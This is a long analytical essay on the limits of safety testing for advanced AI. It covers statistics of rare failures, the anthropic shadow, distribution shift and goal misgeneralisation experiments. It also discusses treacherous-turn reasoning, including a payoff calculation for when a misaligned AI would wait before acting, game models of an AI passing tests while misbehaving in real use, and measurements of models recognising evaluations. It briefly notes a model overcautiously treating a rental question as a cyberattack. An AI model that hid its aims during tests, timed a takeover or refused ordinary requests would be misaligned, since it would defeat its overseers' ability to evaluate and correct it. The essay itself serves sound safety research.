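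Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats aviation's one-in-a-billion standard as an analogy and rejects it as a target for AI. Aviation has records of past accidents and well-defined ways in which a system can fail, while alignment has neither, and an AI's behaviour is not stable enough for such a calculation. Navaie adds that a capable AI can meet an effectively unlimited range of situations, so no finite set of tests can cover them all. These are good reasons to distrust any precise figure, including 1 in 10,000. But the rule of three assumes a fixed risk and independent trials, and when those assumptions fail, a clean record usually supports less than the rule suggests.

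### Questions that science can ask but not answer

The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972), in *Science and Trans-Science*, called questions of this kind "trans-scientific". They are questions of fact that can be stated in scientific terms, but science cannot answer them. One of his examples was the effect of weak radiation on mice. Experiments at high doses suggested that a dose of 150 millirems, slightly less than the yearly dose regulators then accepted for people, would raise the mutation rate by half a percent. Checking this directly would take eight billion mice for 95% confidence, or 195 million for 60%.

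Another example was a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor. Engineers had estimated the chance at about one in ten million per reactor per year by listing the ways components could fail and combining the known failure rates. Weinberg distrusted such estimates, partly because nobody could prove that the list was complete. Checking the figure directly would require something like running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even then, only one accident would be expected at the estimated rate. By the rule of three, an accident-free record would have to be three times as long to show that the rate was no higher.

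Weinberg wanted scientists to answer every part of a question that science could answer. The rest would go to adversarial hearings, where opposing experts face cross-examination, or to politics if values were at stake. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, published under the same title, *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it only cannot answer with current knowledge.

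No advance in knowledge would make it acceptable to measure the risk of extinction from superintelligence by running 30,000 lethal trials. That makes the question harder to answer than Weinberg's examples, since a laboratory with enough money could have run the mouse experiment and counted the mice afterwards. But a good theory of how AI systems work might provide another way to answer it.

### Why driverless cars are different

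Driverless cars began with the same shortage of evidence. Road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, but Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, so there was roughly one death per 100 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their answer as 275 million miles without a death, at 95% confidence. This follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles.

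At the time, no developer had logged much more than a million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million. The researchers calculated that measuring the death rate to within a fifth of its true value, rather than just putting a limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. It would take that many miles because an estimate that precise requires observing nearly 100 deaths.

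Safety engineers discussed these figures in 2025. In a message quoted by Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defended RAND's conclusion for cases where the only evidence is the distance driven without accident. He added that the calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Another message in the discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

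By 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had data on 271 million miles without a human driver (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). Waymo calculated that its cars had been in 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million of its miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

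The distance is almost the same as RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure was for a record with no deaths, while Waymo's result depends on crashes that did happen. If 841 fewer crashes is a reduction of 82%, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo's cars had about 185. Those 185 crashes make it possible to estimate a rate and compare it with the human one. But human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance, too few for a comparison of deaths to show much about whether Waymo's cars were safer.

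So the people who ride in these cars or drive near them have been part of the trial, and society accepted this because each failure did limited harm. Engineers could examine a crash while the other cars stayed on the road. Nobody could estimate the risk of extinction this way, because the first failure of that kind would leave nobody alive to record it.

### The anthropic shadow

Even if people had been through many dangerous trials and survived every one, it would be unclear what this showed. Only survivors could look back on the record, and they would see no catastrophe in it however dangerous the trials had been.

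*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) examines this puzzle for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Scientists estimate how often these happen from the traces they leave in the ground, but nobody could ever find traces of a recent impact large enough to have prevented humans from existing. The "anthropic shadow" is the part of possible history that no observer could discover in their own past.

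Their simplest model has two numbers. P is the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. There are two ways for people to be around afterwards. Either nothing happened, with probability 1 − P, or the catastrophe happened and they survived, with probability PQ. Among the histories that contain survivors, the share that also contain a catastrophe is:

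PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to 5% divided by 55%, or one in eleven. The true risk is 5.5 times the estimate survivors would get from their history. As Q approaches zero, that ratio grows without limit, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe them out.

They used this to criticise a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had reasoned that cosmic rays strike the Earth and the Moon with more energy than any accelerator could produce in the near future. Since both have survived this for about 4.5 billion years, the experiments should be safe too. Ćirković and colleagues replied that the Earth's survival is no reassurance, because nobody could have observed anything else. They preferred an estimate by Max Tegmark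 and Bostrom, which was meant to avoid this problem by using how late the Earth formed compared with other planets.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks that the shadow makes essentially no difference. He holds that people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, and that it does not matter in itself that they could not have had other evidence. He compares two studies of diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat Mediterranean food, the fact that none died young of a heart attack is no evidence about the food, because the researcher picked people who had already lived to 100. But if the researcher chose ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

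To decide which study humanity's position resembles, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and is in no danger from volcanoes on Earth. She learns that people on Earth have survived for many generations and reasonably concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything about the eruptions that Jill knows. Their knowledge differs only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on volcanoes. So he should draw the same conclusion, even though a fatal eruption would have prevented him from existing.

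Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but says that it gives the frequency survivors should expect to find if they already know the risk. To work out the risk from the frequency, survivors also have to consider how likely it was that anyone would survive. Suppose there has been one eruption in eleven periods, and that Q is 10%. Among survivors, a record of one eruption is about four times as likely if the risk is 50% as it is if the risk is one in eleven. But the chance of surviving all eleven periods is only about 1 in 700 at the higher risk, compared with 39% at the lower one. Survival therefore favours the lower risk by about 280 to 1, and the two effects together favour it by about 72 to 1.

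The general formula shows why the observed frequency is the right guide. The probability that n periods contain exactly k eruptions, all of them survived, is proportional to:

Pᵏ (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ Qᵏ

If Q is known, the last factor is the same for every value of P, so it does not affect comparisons between them. The value that fits best is k/n, as it would be for tosses of a biased coin. Ćirković and colleagues give the same formula, with different letters, when they extend their model to several disasters.

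Thomas's argument seems right to that extent, though he admits that part of it rests on a disputed principle. He thinks people should match their beliefs to known chances from their actual situation. Some philosophers would start instead from an imagined state in which a person does not yet know who they are. The number of people in each possible world can then affect the answer. Others had raised doubts about the shadow before Thomas. EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* lists Toby Crisford's 2022 essay "Against Anthropic Shadow".

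### Three survived tries

Suppose humanity has survived three critical tries, and consider two hypotheses: a risk of 1% per try and a risk of 50%. The chance of surviving all three is 0.99³, or about 97%, if the risk is 1%, and 0.5³, or 12.5%, if it is 50%. Under ordinary updating, survival therefore favours the lower risk by about 7.8 to 1. Shadow reasoning takes as given that the people doing the calculation are alive. They would then see three successes under either hypothesis, so the record favours neither and the ratio is 1 to 1.

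Someone who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely would, after ordinary updating, be about 89% confident in the lower risk and expect a 6.6% chance of disaster on the fourth try. On the shadow view, they would stay at 50% confidence and expect a 25.5% chance of disaster. That difference is large enough to matter when deciding whether to go ahead.

But even if Thomas is right and survival does count, three successes are too few to be good evidence against anything but very high risks. They are about 1.3 times as likely if the risk per trial is 1% as if it is 10%, and only about 1.03 times as likely if it is 1 in 10,000 as if it is 1%.

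Nobody has run a superintelligence, so there are no trials to count. Without trials, the rule of three gives no upper limit on the risk, and neither ordinary updating nor shadow reasoning changes the estimate. Years of using weaker AI do not add to this count. Everyone would have survived GPT-2 whether superintelligence is safe or deadly, so having survived it favours neither possibility. The behaviour of weaker systems may still reveal something about stronger ones, but that requires an argument connecting the two. Ćirković and colleagues, who were writing mostly about natural hazards, observe that deep history seldom provides statistics on dangers that people create. At present, the lack of data is a much bigger obstacle than any bias that arises because only survivors can examine it.

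### Near misses

The shadow also covers only failures that leave no survivors. The eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago may have cut the human population to around 1,000, but people survived, so geologists can study it today. The misbehaviour of AI agents that companies reported in 2026 also left people alive to investigate it.

Near misses can shorten the record needed, provided people know the ratio of near misses to disasters. On American roads in 2013, there were about 70 reported injuries for every death. If driverless cars had the same ratio, engineers could use injuries to estimate the death rate long before there were enough deaths to measure it directly. Suppose people somehow knew that 99 out of every 100 attempts by an AI to take over would fail in plain view. Then 300 independent trials without any attempt would support the 1 in 10,000 limit, because by the rule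 of three attempts would happen in at most 1% of trials, and only 1 in 100 attempts would succeed.

Nobody knows that ratio for AI, and it would be very unfavourable if AIs waited until they were almost sure to win. A long period without a visible takeover attempt is therefore weaker evidence of safety than such an attempt would be of danger.

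## Why is a test that is safe to run not a test of the dangerous case?

The rule of three bounds the risk only under the conditions of the trials. Many people still hope that engineers could test an AI somewhere it can do no harm and release it only if it behaves well. The philosopher John Danaher called this the "safety test objection" to fears of catastrophe. *Context disaster*, an article on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote about alignment, answers the objection by comparing two barrels. Someone can use random draws from the first barrel to estimate what else is likely to come out of it, but they can't use those draws to predict what will come out of the second unless they have some reason to think its contents are similar.

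### What a sample can guarantee

Suppose a company tests a customer-service program on English questions, and the program gives a harmful answer to one in a thousand. After release, three in ten questions are in Welsh. The test results still hold for the English questions, but the program could answer every Welsh question harmfully and the test would not have shown it.

Statisticians describe this with distributions, which give the probability of each situation a system might meet. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of situations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no situations in common. In the example it is 0.3, because Welsh questions make up none of the test and 30% of use.

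The situations in which the system fails are also a set. Their probability therefore can't differ between testing and use by more than the distance, which gives a standard bound:

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in testing + total variation distance

With a failure rate of 0.1% in testing and a distance of 0.3, the upper bound on the failure rate in use is 30.1%. This is the worst case, and the program might handle Welsh well. But more tests in English would hardly lower the bound. After a million independent tests without a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate in testing below 0.0003%, and the bound for use would still be just over 30%.

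If testing and use have no situations in common, the distance between them is 1 and the bound is at least 100%, so it rules nothing out. Conditions that are safe to test and conditions that are lethal never overlap, by definition. The bound also assumes that the system stays the same, so that it would respond to a given situation in use just as it did in testing, but a superintelligence would be a different system from the weaker AIs that people had tested.

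Some differences between testing and use are harmless. For most machines, it doesn't matter if they are tested in America and used in Australia. If a bridge's strength doesn't depend on the day of the week, engineers who test it on a Tuesday can treat Wednesday as the same situation. But they need to know already that the day doesn't matter, because tests run only on Tuesdays couldn't show it.

Yudkowsky writes in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that a difference between training and use "takes all mathematical guarantees and throws them out the window." That is too strong where the conditions of training and use overlap, but it is right about lethal conditions. The mathematics doesn't settle whether an AI would behave differently once it could win, as Arbital accepts.

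### What changes when an AI could win

The AI has options in the dangerous case that it did not have in the safe test. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, Bob's trial as mock dictator of a town would be a poor test even if nobody watched him, because it would leave out the choice of whether to send the army to "oversee" the next election, which is the one that matters.

For Yudkowsky's trustee, the new option is to steal a billion dollars. Suppose the trustee values their job and reputation at $500,000 and steals any sum worth more to them than that. They will return ten dollars every time, even in a thousand trials, but keep the billion. An honest trustee would also return the ten dollars every time, so the small trials screen out only people who would steal ten dollars. The trustee would act this way even without suspecting a test, so this is a separate problem from a system behaving well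 because someone is watching.

Researchers could try to give a weak AI a false opportunity to take over and train it not to take that opportunity. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI weak enough to be fooled by this is not the AI that will face the real choice. An AI that is told it has a weapon is also in a different situation from one that has built a weapon and understands in detail how it works.

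The AI's abilities will have changed too. Yudkowsky compares this to philosophers in a Greek city trying to choose a future dictator by watching how a boy behaves. By the time the boy takes power, both his brain and his job will be different. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that greater intelligence opens up new ways of thinking as well as new things to do. At that stage, new faults could appear, or faults that developers thought they had fixed could return.

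He roughly estimates how many problems might appear late. An AI may behave better to deceive its makers, but only once it is fairly capable. If this problem appears about as early as a typical one, about half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after it does. This estimate is a guess based on a single example. It also implies that people should be able to study the other half by the time deception appears. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that current models already show some deception.

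Self-understanding matters because an AI can't act on an opportunity it doesn't recognise. A weak AI might have a harmful aim without working out that people stand in its way. In Yudkowsky's view, an AI doesn't face the real choice of whether to act until it knows the relevant facts, expects to win, and sees little to gain from waiting another month.

By then, the AI may also be a successor that earlier AIs designed. People who had studied the earlier ones closely would need a theory of how those AIs' aims carried over to the new design. The surroundings will be unfamiliar to the operators as well. Yudkowsky points out that they will have learned their habits and methods on systems that could not kill them, and that those methods may fail on systems that can.

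In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, one commenter suggested that the two sides disagree about how many of these differences matter. Yudkowsky thinks that a single one would probably be fatal, while the optimists think either that it would take more or that each is less likely to matter. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five differences, each with an independent 10% chance of breaking an AI's alignment, and that one break is enough to be fatal. The total risk is then about 41%, but it falls to about 5% if each chance is 1%.

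Yudkowsky and Soares use Newtonian mechanics to show that even a theory with an excellent record can fail under new conditions. They imagine aliens who offer humanity great wealth for delivering a package to another star, but will destroy the Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws could support their plan with an enormous number of successful predictions. At 17 kilometres a second, a typical speed for a fast space probe, Newton's formula for the energy of a moving object is wrong by only two or three parts in a billion. But at nine-tenths of the speed of light, the package would need more than three times the energy the formula gives.

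The scientists would have had a few small warnings, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator would have had to refuse permission because of that discrepancy, despite a great deal of evidence for Newton's laws. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any real regulator would do so. The example is also somewhat encouraging, because Einstein worked out the correct laws without anyone travelling at such speeds. But he did it by finding a better theory, and more tests of Newton's laws on slow objects would not have helped.

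### More options, more ways to go wrong

An AI's behaviour can turn harmful because the AI can do more, even if its aims stay the same. Arbital calls this "more options, more problems." In *Unforeseen maximum*, Yudkowsky explains the mistake behind it. Someone picks a goal because the best way they can think of to achieve it is good, but the AI finds a way they had not thought of.

The smiling AI of his 2008 chapter is an example. The table gives it three options, with invented scores.

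| Option | Smiles produced | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| Do its assigned work well | 1,000 | +10 |
| Give people heroin | 1,000,000 | −100 |
| Turn everything into tiny smiling faces | more than anyone could count | worse than anything else |

At every stage, the AI picks the available option that produces the most smiles. Testing it while it can only do its assigned work would accurately show what it does at that stage, but would provide no evidence of what it will do once it can obtain heroin.

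Correcting the AI along the way may not help. In Arbital's version of the story, the AI first discovers that it can produce smiles by tickling people, and its programmers stop it from doing that. This blocks one way of producing smiles but doesn't change the AI's goal of producing them.

Arbital also connects the problem to what it calls Goodhart's Curse. Any measure of what people want will overrate some options and underrate others, and an AI that always picks the option with the highest score will tend to pick one that the measure overrates. More options make this worse. Suppose all the options are equally good for people and the errors in the measure follow a bell curve. On average, the measure will overrate the highest-scoring option by about 1.5 standard deviations if there are ten options, and by about 4.9 if there are a million.

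Because that growth is slow, a longer list of ordinary options would not by itself make a decent AI deadly. The danger comes from new kinds of options, such as molecular smiles, where the measure may be wrong by far more than its designers have ever seen. Watching the AI do office work would not show how it rates such options.

### Experiments in which behaviour failed to carry over

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of an AI that keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin after training, the agents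 still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Every agent had a correct reward, and no test on the original levels could have shown the problem, because an agent that tries to get the coin and one that tries to go right do the same thing there. On the changed levels in *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small gap may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from trying to get the coin.

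In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice contradicted their training, in which the target was always both yellow and a line. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in an AI that learns to label computer code. Even if every training label is correct, the AI might learn to give either the true label or the label a human engineer would give, and these differ on code that would fool the engineer.

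Language models have shown similar failures. Irving worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that Google DeepMind trained to answer factual questions without saying racist things. In about 2022 the team also trained it to write poetry. It still answered factual questions decently, but it was "very happy to write incredibly horrible poetry about racism." This is one researcher's recollection of an old model, without figures.

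*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on the same kind of problem. Earlier research had found that a model trained to write insecure code may also start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. One proposed remedy is to mix the bad examples with harmless ones. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, then asked it general questions, such as how to make money quickly. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they added an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as Python code, the figure rose to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, a later model, it rose from at most 2.1% to 31.2%.

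The general questions had not changed, and the instruction resembled the bad part of the training data but did not ask for bad behaviour. In another version, the researchers mixed ordinary recipes with poisonous fish recipes. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

Suppose the misalignment rate on the standard test is 0.4%, and a tenth of real requests arrive in the Python format. The distance is then 0.1, so the bound allows a rate of up to 10.4%. At the measured rates, the real rate would be about 2.6%, which is well within the bound but more than six times the test result.

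Dubiński and colleagues call their experiment small-scale and artificial. They knew which cue to try because they had chosen the bad examples and added them to the training data deliberately. A developer who did not know what was wrong with the data would have had less idea where to look. Mixing in harmless data did nearly remove the bad behaviour from ordinary conversations, and it often reduced the behaviour even when the cue was present.

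A model can also behave differently when it acts than when it talks. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a study in which researchers trained a misaligned model on people's ratings of its answers. The model then behaved well in conversational tests, but not when it carried out tasks as an agent.

### What does carry over

Some of the same experiments also support the optimists. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour when it moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level. The agents learned to go after coins anywhere, including the first four-fifths, where they had never seen one during training.

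The 2% result offers little reassurance about the lethal case, because it required examples of the new condition, which nobody can safely supply when the condition is lethal. The other result is more encouraging, because it shows that enough variety within a limited range can sometimes teach an AI the intended goal well enough that the AI still pursues it outside that range. But the researchers already knew that they had to vary the coin's position. They also moved the coin within the same game, and the agents had not become more capable in the meantime.

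Behaviour in new conditions may also be more predictable than these failures suggest. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them with one target first and a different one later. They then had the agents choose between objects in 276 pairs, including colours and shapes that none of the agents had seen in training. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a simple score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would choose more often.

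They also found patterns in how training produced these preferences. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and a preference acquired in the first stage could survive the second. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history, and it worked even for kinds of training they had not used to build it. Such knowledge could narrow the gap between testing and use. However, they developed the model by running agents in the new mazes and recording what the agents did. Checking such a model for a superintelligence under lethal conditions would require running the superintelligence under those conditions.

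There is some evidence of this kind for language models too. *ClawSafety* (2026) reports Plaut's finding that safety training survives when developers later train a model to be more helpful. This held for models working as agents, though the balance between safety and helpfulness differed from that in conversation.

A more ambitious reply is that better models will generalise better. Irving recalls Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, arguing in 2018 or 2019 that developers could train a model on good behaviour, scale it up and expect the good behaviour to generalise. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours, made a similar point about Sparrow, suggesting that a much more capable model would surely understand that a rule against racism covers racist poetry.

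Irving replied that Claude Fable, a leading model of 2026, had recently treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack. He accepted that generalisation may improve as models do, but said that people "shouldn't be banking on that to the degree that we are." His example is only an anecdote, and the model erred on the side of caution. His main argument is that all the evidence so far comes from models whose work people can mostly still understand and correct. He expects that to change somewhere above human ability, and nobody has data from models past that point.

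Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that an AI's skills carry over to new conditions more readily than its aims do. Training can correct a false belief about the world because the belief leads to failed predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong aim that still produces the right behaviour in training. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection rewarded only leaving descendants, and it produced people whose skills extend to flying to the Moon but who use contraception to avoid having children.

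Evolution is a single case, and AI developers can vary the training and inspect the results in ways that natural selection could not. But his distinction still weakens Reed's reply. A more capable model will be better at working out facts about the world, such as the fact that its makers would object to racist poetry. Whether it then declines to write the poem depends on its aims, and the CoinRun agents became skilled at the game without learning to pursue the coin.

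## What does good behaviour show if the system can tell it is being tested?

A system that makes plans may behave well in a test because it can tell that it is being tested. A bridge, by contrast, holds up a test lorry for the same reasons that it holds up ordinary traffic. The agents in the CoinRun experiments had learned the wrong goal, but they did nothing to hide it, so moving the coin was enough to expose the fault.

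A system doesn't need to be conscious or malicious to behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode during them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) also describes an experiment on digital organisms whose designers wanted to keep them from copying themselves too quickly. The designers checked the copying rate only during particular periods, and the organisms evolved to copy slowly then and quickly the rest of the time.

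### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with harmful aims behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off, and turns against them once it is strong enough to win. An AI with good aims would also behave well while it was weak, so people could not tell the two apart by watching them at that stage.

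For an AI to wait like this, misbehaving now has to pay less than waiting. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success today and would have an 80% chance in a year, and that a failed attempt would end its prospects. If s is the chance that it will still be running with the same aims in a year, waiting pays when:

s × 80% > 5%

This holds whenever s is above 6.25%, so the AI would wait even if it expected its makers to retrain it first. If they replaced each model within months with one that had different aims, s could fall below that figure. The AI would then do better to act early, even though it would probably fail. An AI that cares only about its present task has no reason to wait.

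### What five passed tests are worth

Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that a new system is misaligned, and it then passes five tests. What they should believe afterwards depends on how likely a misaligned system was to pass. If an aligned system always passes, and a misaligned one passes each test independently with probability q, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the system is misaligned as:

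0.3q⁵ / (0.3q⁵ + 0.7)

| Chance that a misaligned system fails each test | Chance that it passes all five | Chance of misalignment after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 30% |
| 10% | 59% | about 20% |
| 50% | 3% | about 1.3% |

The five results are the same in every row. If a misaligned system would always have passed these tests, people learn nothing about the tested system's aims from them, no matter how many they run.

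People usually don't know which row applies. Suppose they start with a 30% chance that a system is misaligned. They assume that aligned systems always pass, that half of misaligned systems also always pass, and that the other half fail each test with probability 50%. More tests would never bring the chance of misalignment below about 18%, because they could only rule out the systems that sometimes fail. Good behaviour could even count slightly against a system. If an aligned system instead makes an honest mistake in one test in twenty, while a misaligned one takes care never to fail, five passes raise the chance of misalignment from 30% to about 36%.

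### A game between the testers and the AI

Kovařík and colleagues let the AI choose how to behave instead of assuming a fixed pass rate. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and notices any insecure code it writes in them. If the company finds none, it uses the assistant 10,000 times. The company starts with even odds that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that the assistant would prefer to write insecure code in real use. The assistant cares only about what happens in real use.

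Suppose a company starts with even odds that its assistant is misaligned, and the assistant writes no insecure code in 1,000 tests. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time regardless of the situation, this result lowers the chance that the assistant is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant could always tell tests from real use and would behave well in every test, the chance is still 50%.

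Tests are more useful when the assistant can't tell them from real use, because it then has to misbehave at the same rate in both. If it gains nothing from behaving well in use, its best rate of misbehaviour gives it a 37% chance of passing, and it would then write about ten pieces of insecure code in 10,000 uses. The company would catch it 63% of the time and suffer only limited harm otherwise. If the assistant passed, the chance that it was misaligned would still be about 27%.

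Ten pieces of insecure code might be tolerable, but in a critical try a single failure would be fatal. If the assistant could achieve its goals by misbehaving just once in the 10,000 uses, a similar calculation gives it about a 72% chance of passing every test and then succeeding. The tests protect people less in this case because the assistant has ten chances to misbehave in use for every test it faces.

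In another version of the game, the AI sometimes sees something that could appear only in a test or only in real use. If real use is likely to contain such a sign, the AI may do best to behave well in every test, in which case adding tests does not make the company more likely to catch it. This matters for superintelligence if a real chance to take over looks different from anything people can stage.

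The game shows how much a test's value depends on what the AI knows, but not what any actual AI knows or wants. Kovařík and colleagues call their models basic illustrations and warn against treating results about a model as results about the world. They also consider the evidence that testing will eventually stop working "far from conclusive."

### Two systems that no test can separate

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a more general result from three assumptions:

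1. Evaluators see a system's behaviour only in a limited set of situations.
2. Systems can respond to clues about whether they are in a test.
3. Two possible systems with different aims behave identically in every situation that the evaluators see, but differently in some that they don't.

Under these assumptions, evaluators cannot determine from behavioural tests alone which of the two systems they have. The two systems are equally likely to produce any given set of test results, so they are equally likely to pass under any rule for judging those results.

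The conclusion nearly follows from the third assumption alone. The theorem doesn't show how often training produces such a pair, or that a system that passes its tests is probably misaligned. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find faults and show how a system behaves within the range they cover. In the Bayesian example, the theorem shows that the first row of the table is possible but not how likely it is.

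Santos-Grueiro illustrates the result with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without touching lava. Every test layout has guardrails beside the bridge, but only half of the layouts used after testing have them. One version of the agent always avoids the lava, and another takes a dangerous short cut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs in the test layouts, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other agent failed 0.008% of the time. In the layouts used after testing, those rates rose to 0.024% and 48.4%.

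In a second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to produce one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. On new questions, the model gave the right label every time. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of cases and no valid label in two thirds. A model can therefore have one policy for tests and another for use, although this model's behaviour depended heavily on the exact wording. Santos-Grueiro built the difference in deliberately, so neither demonstration shows that ordinary training would produce it.

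Santos-Grueiro also shows that a system's behaviour can differ only slightly between tests and real use if the clues available to it barely distinguish the two. A simple version of this follows from the total variation bound. Suppose tests and real uses are equally common, and the best possible guesser with access to everything the system sees could tell them apart 55% of the time. The rate of any behaviour could then differ between tests and real use by at most 10 percentage points. If the guesser were right 90% of the time, the rate could differ by as much as 80 points.

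### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell when an AI was being tested. They used 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether its main purpose was to get something done or to assess the AI.

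Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. With a score of 0.89, how often a model behaves in some way could differ by more than 50 percentage points between tests and real use, though the score doesn't show that it does.

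On an earlier benchmark, which Joe Needham and colleagues published in 2025, models scored up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the AI acts as an agent. But the scores on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues changed the questions and the records. They also found that the choice of real conversations could change the ranking of models, since all the models tended to rate conversations with Claude as more natural. Both benchmarks used direct questions, so they measured how well models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they think about tests unprompted.

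Researchers can look for signs that a model knows it is being tested in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs on some tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning that it was in a test 20% of the time to 80% over its training. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

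OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, includes Apollo's results from six simulated environments designed to reveal deception or sabotage. Astra mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples.

These figures are minimums, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also used tools for examining the model's internals. A judge then scored each test from 1 to 10 for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. About 43% of the tests scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,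 2026, on LessWrong) objected that the company had not estimated how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

A model may recognise a test even when people find it realistic. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, and people rated a sample of these at an average of 4.1 out of 5 for realism and related qualities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, passing 90% of the scenarios. Because this model had often remarked on being tested in other evaluations, it would be useful to know how realistic the scenarios seemed to it.

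### What recognition does to behaviour

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with suspicion that content was fake. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that awareness of being tested had been making it behave better.

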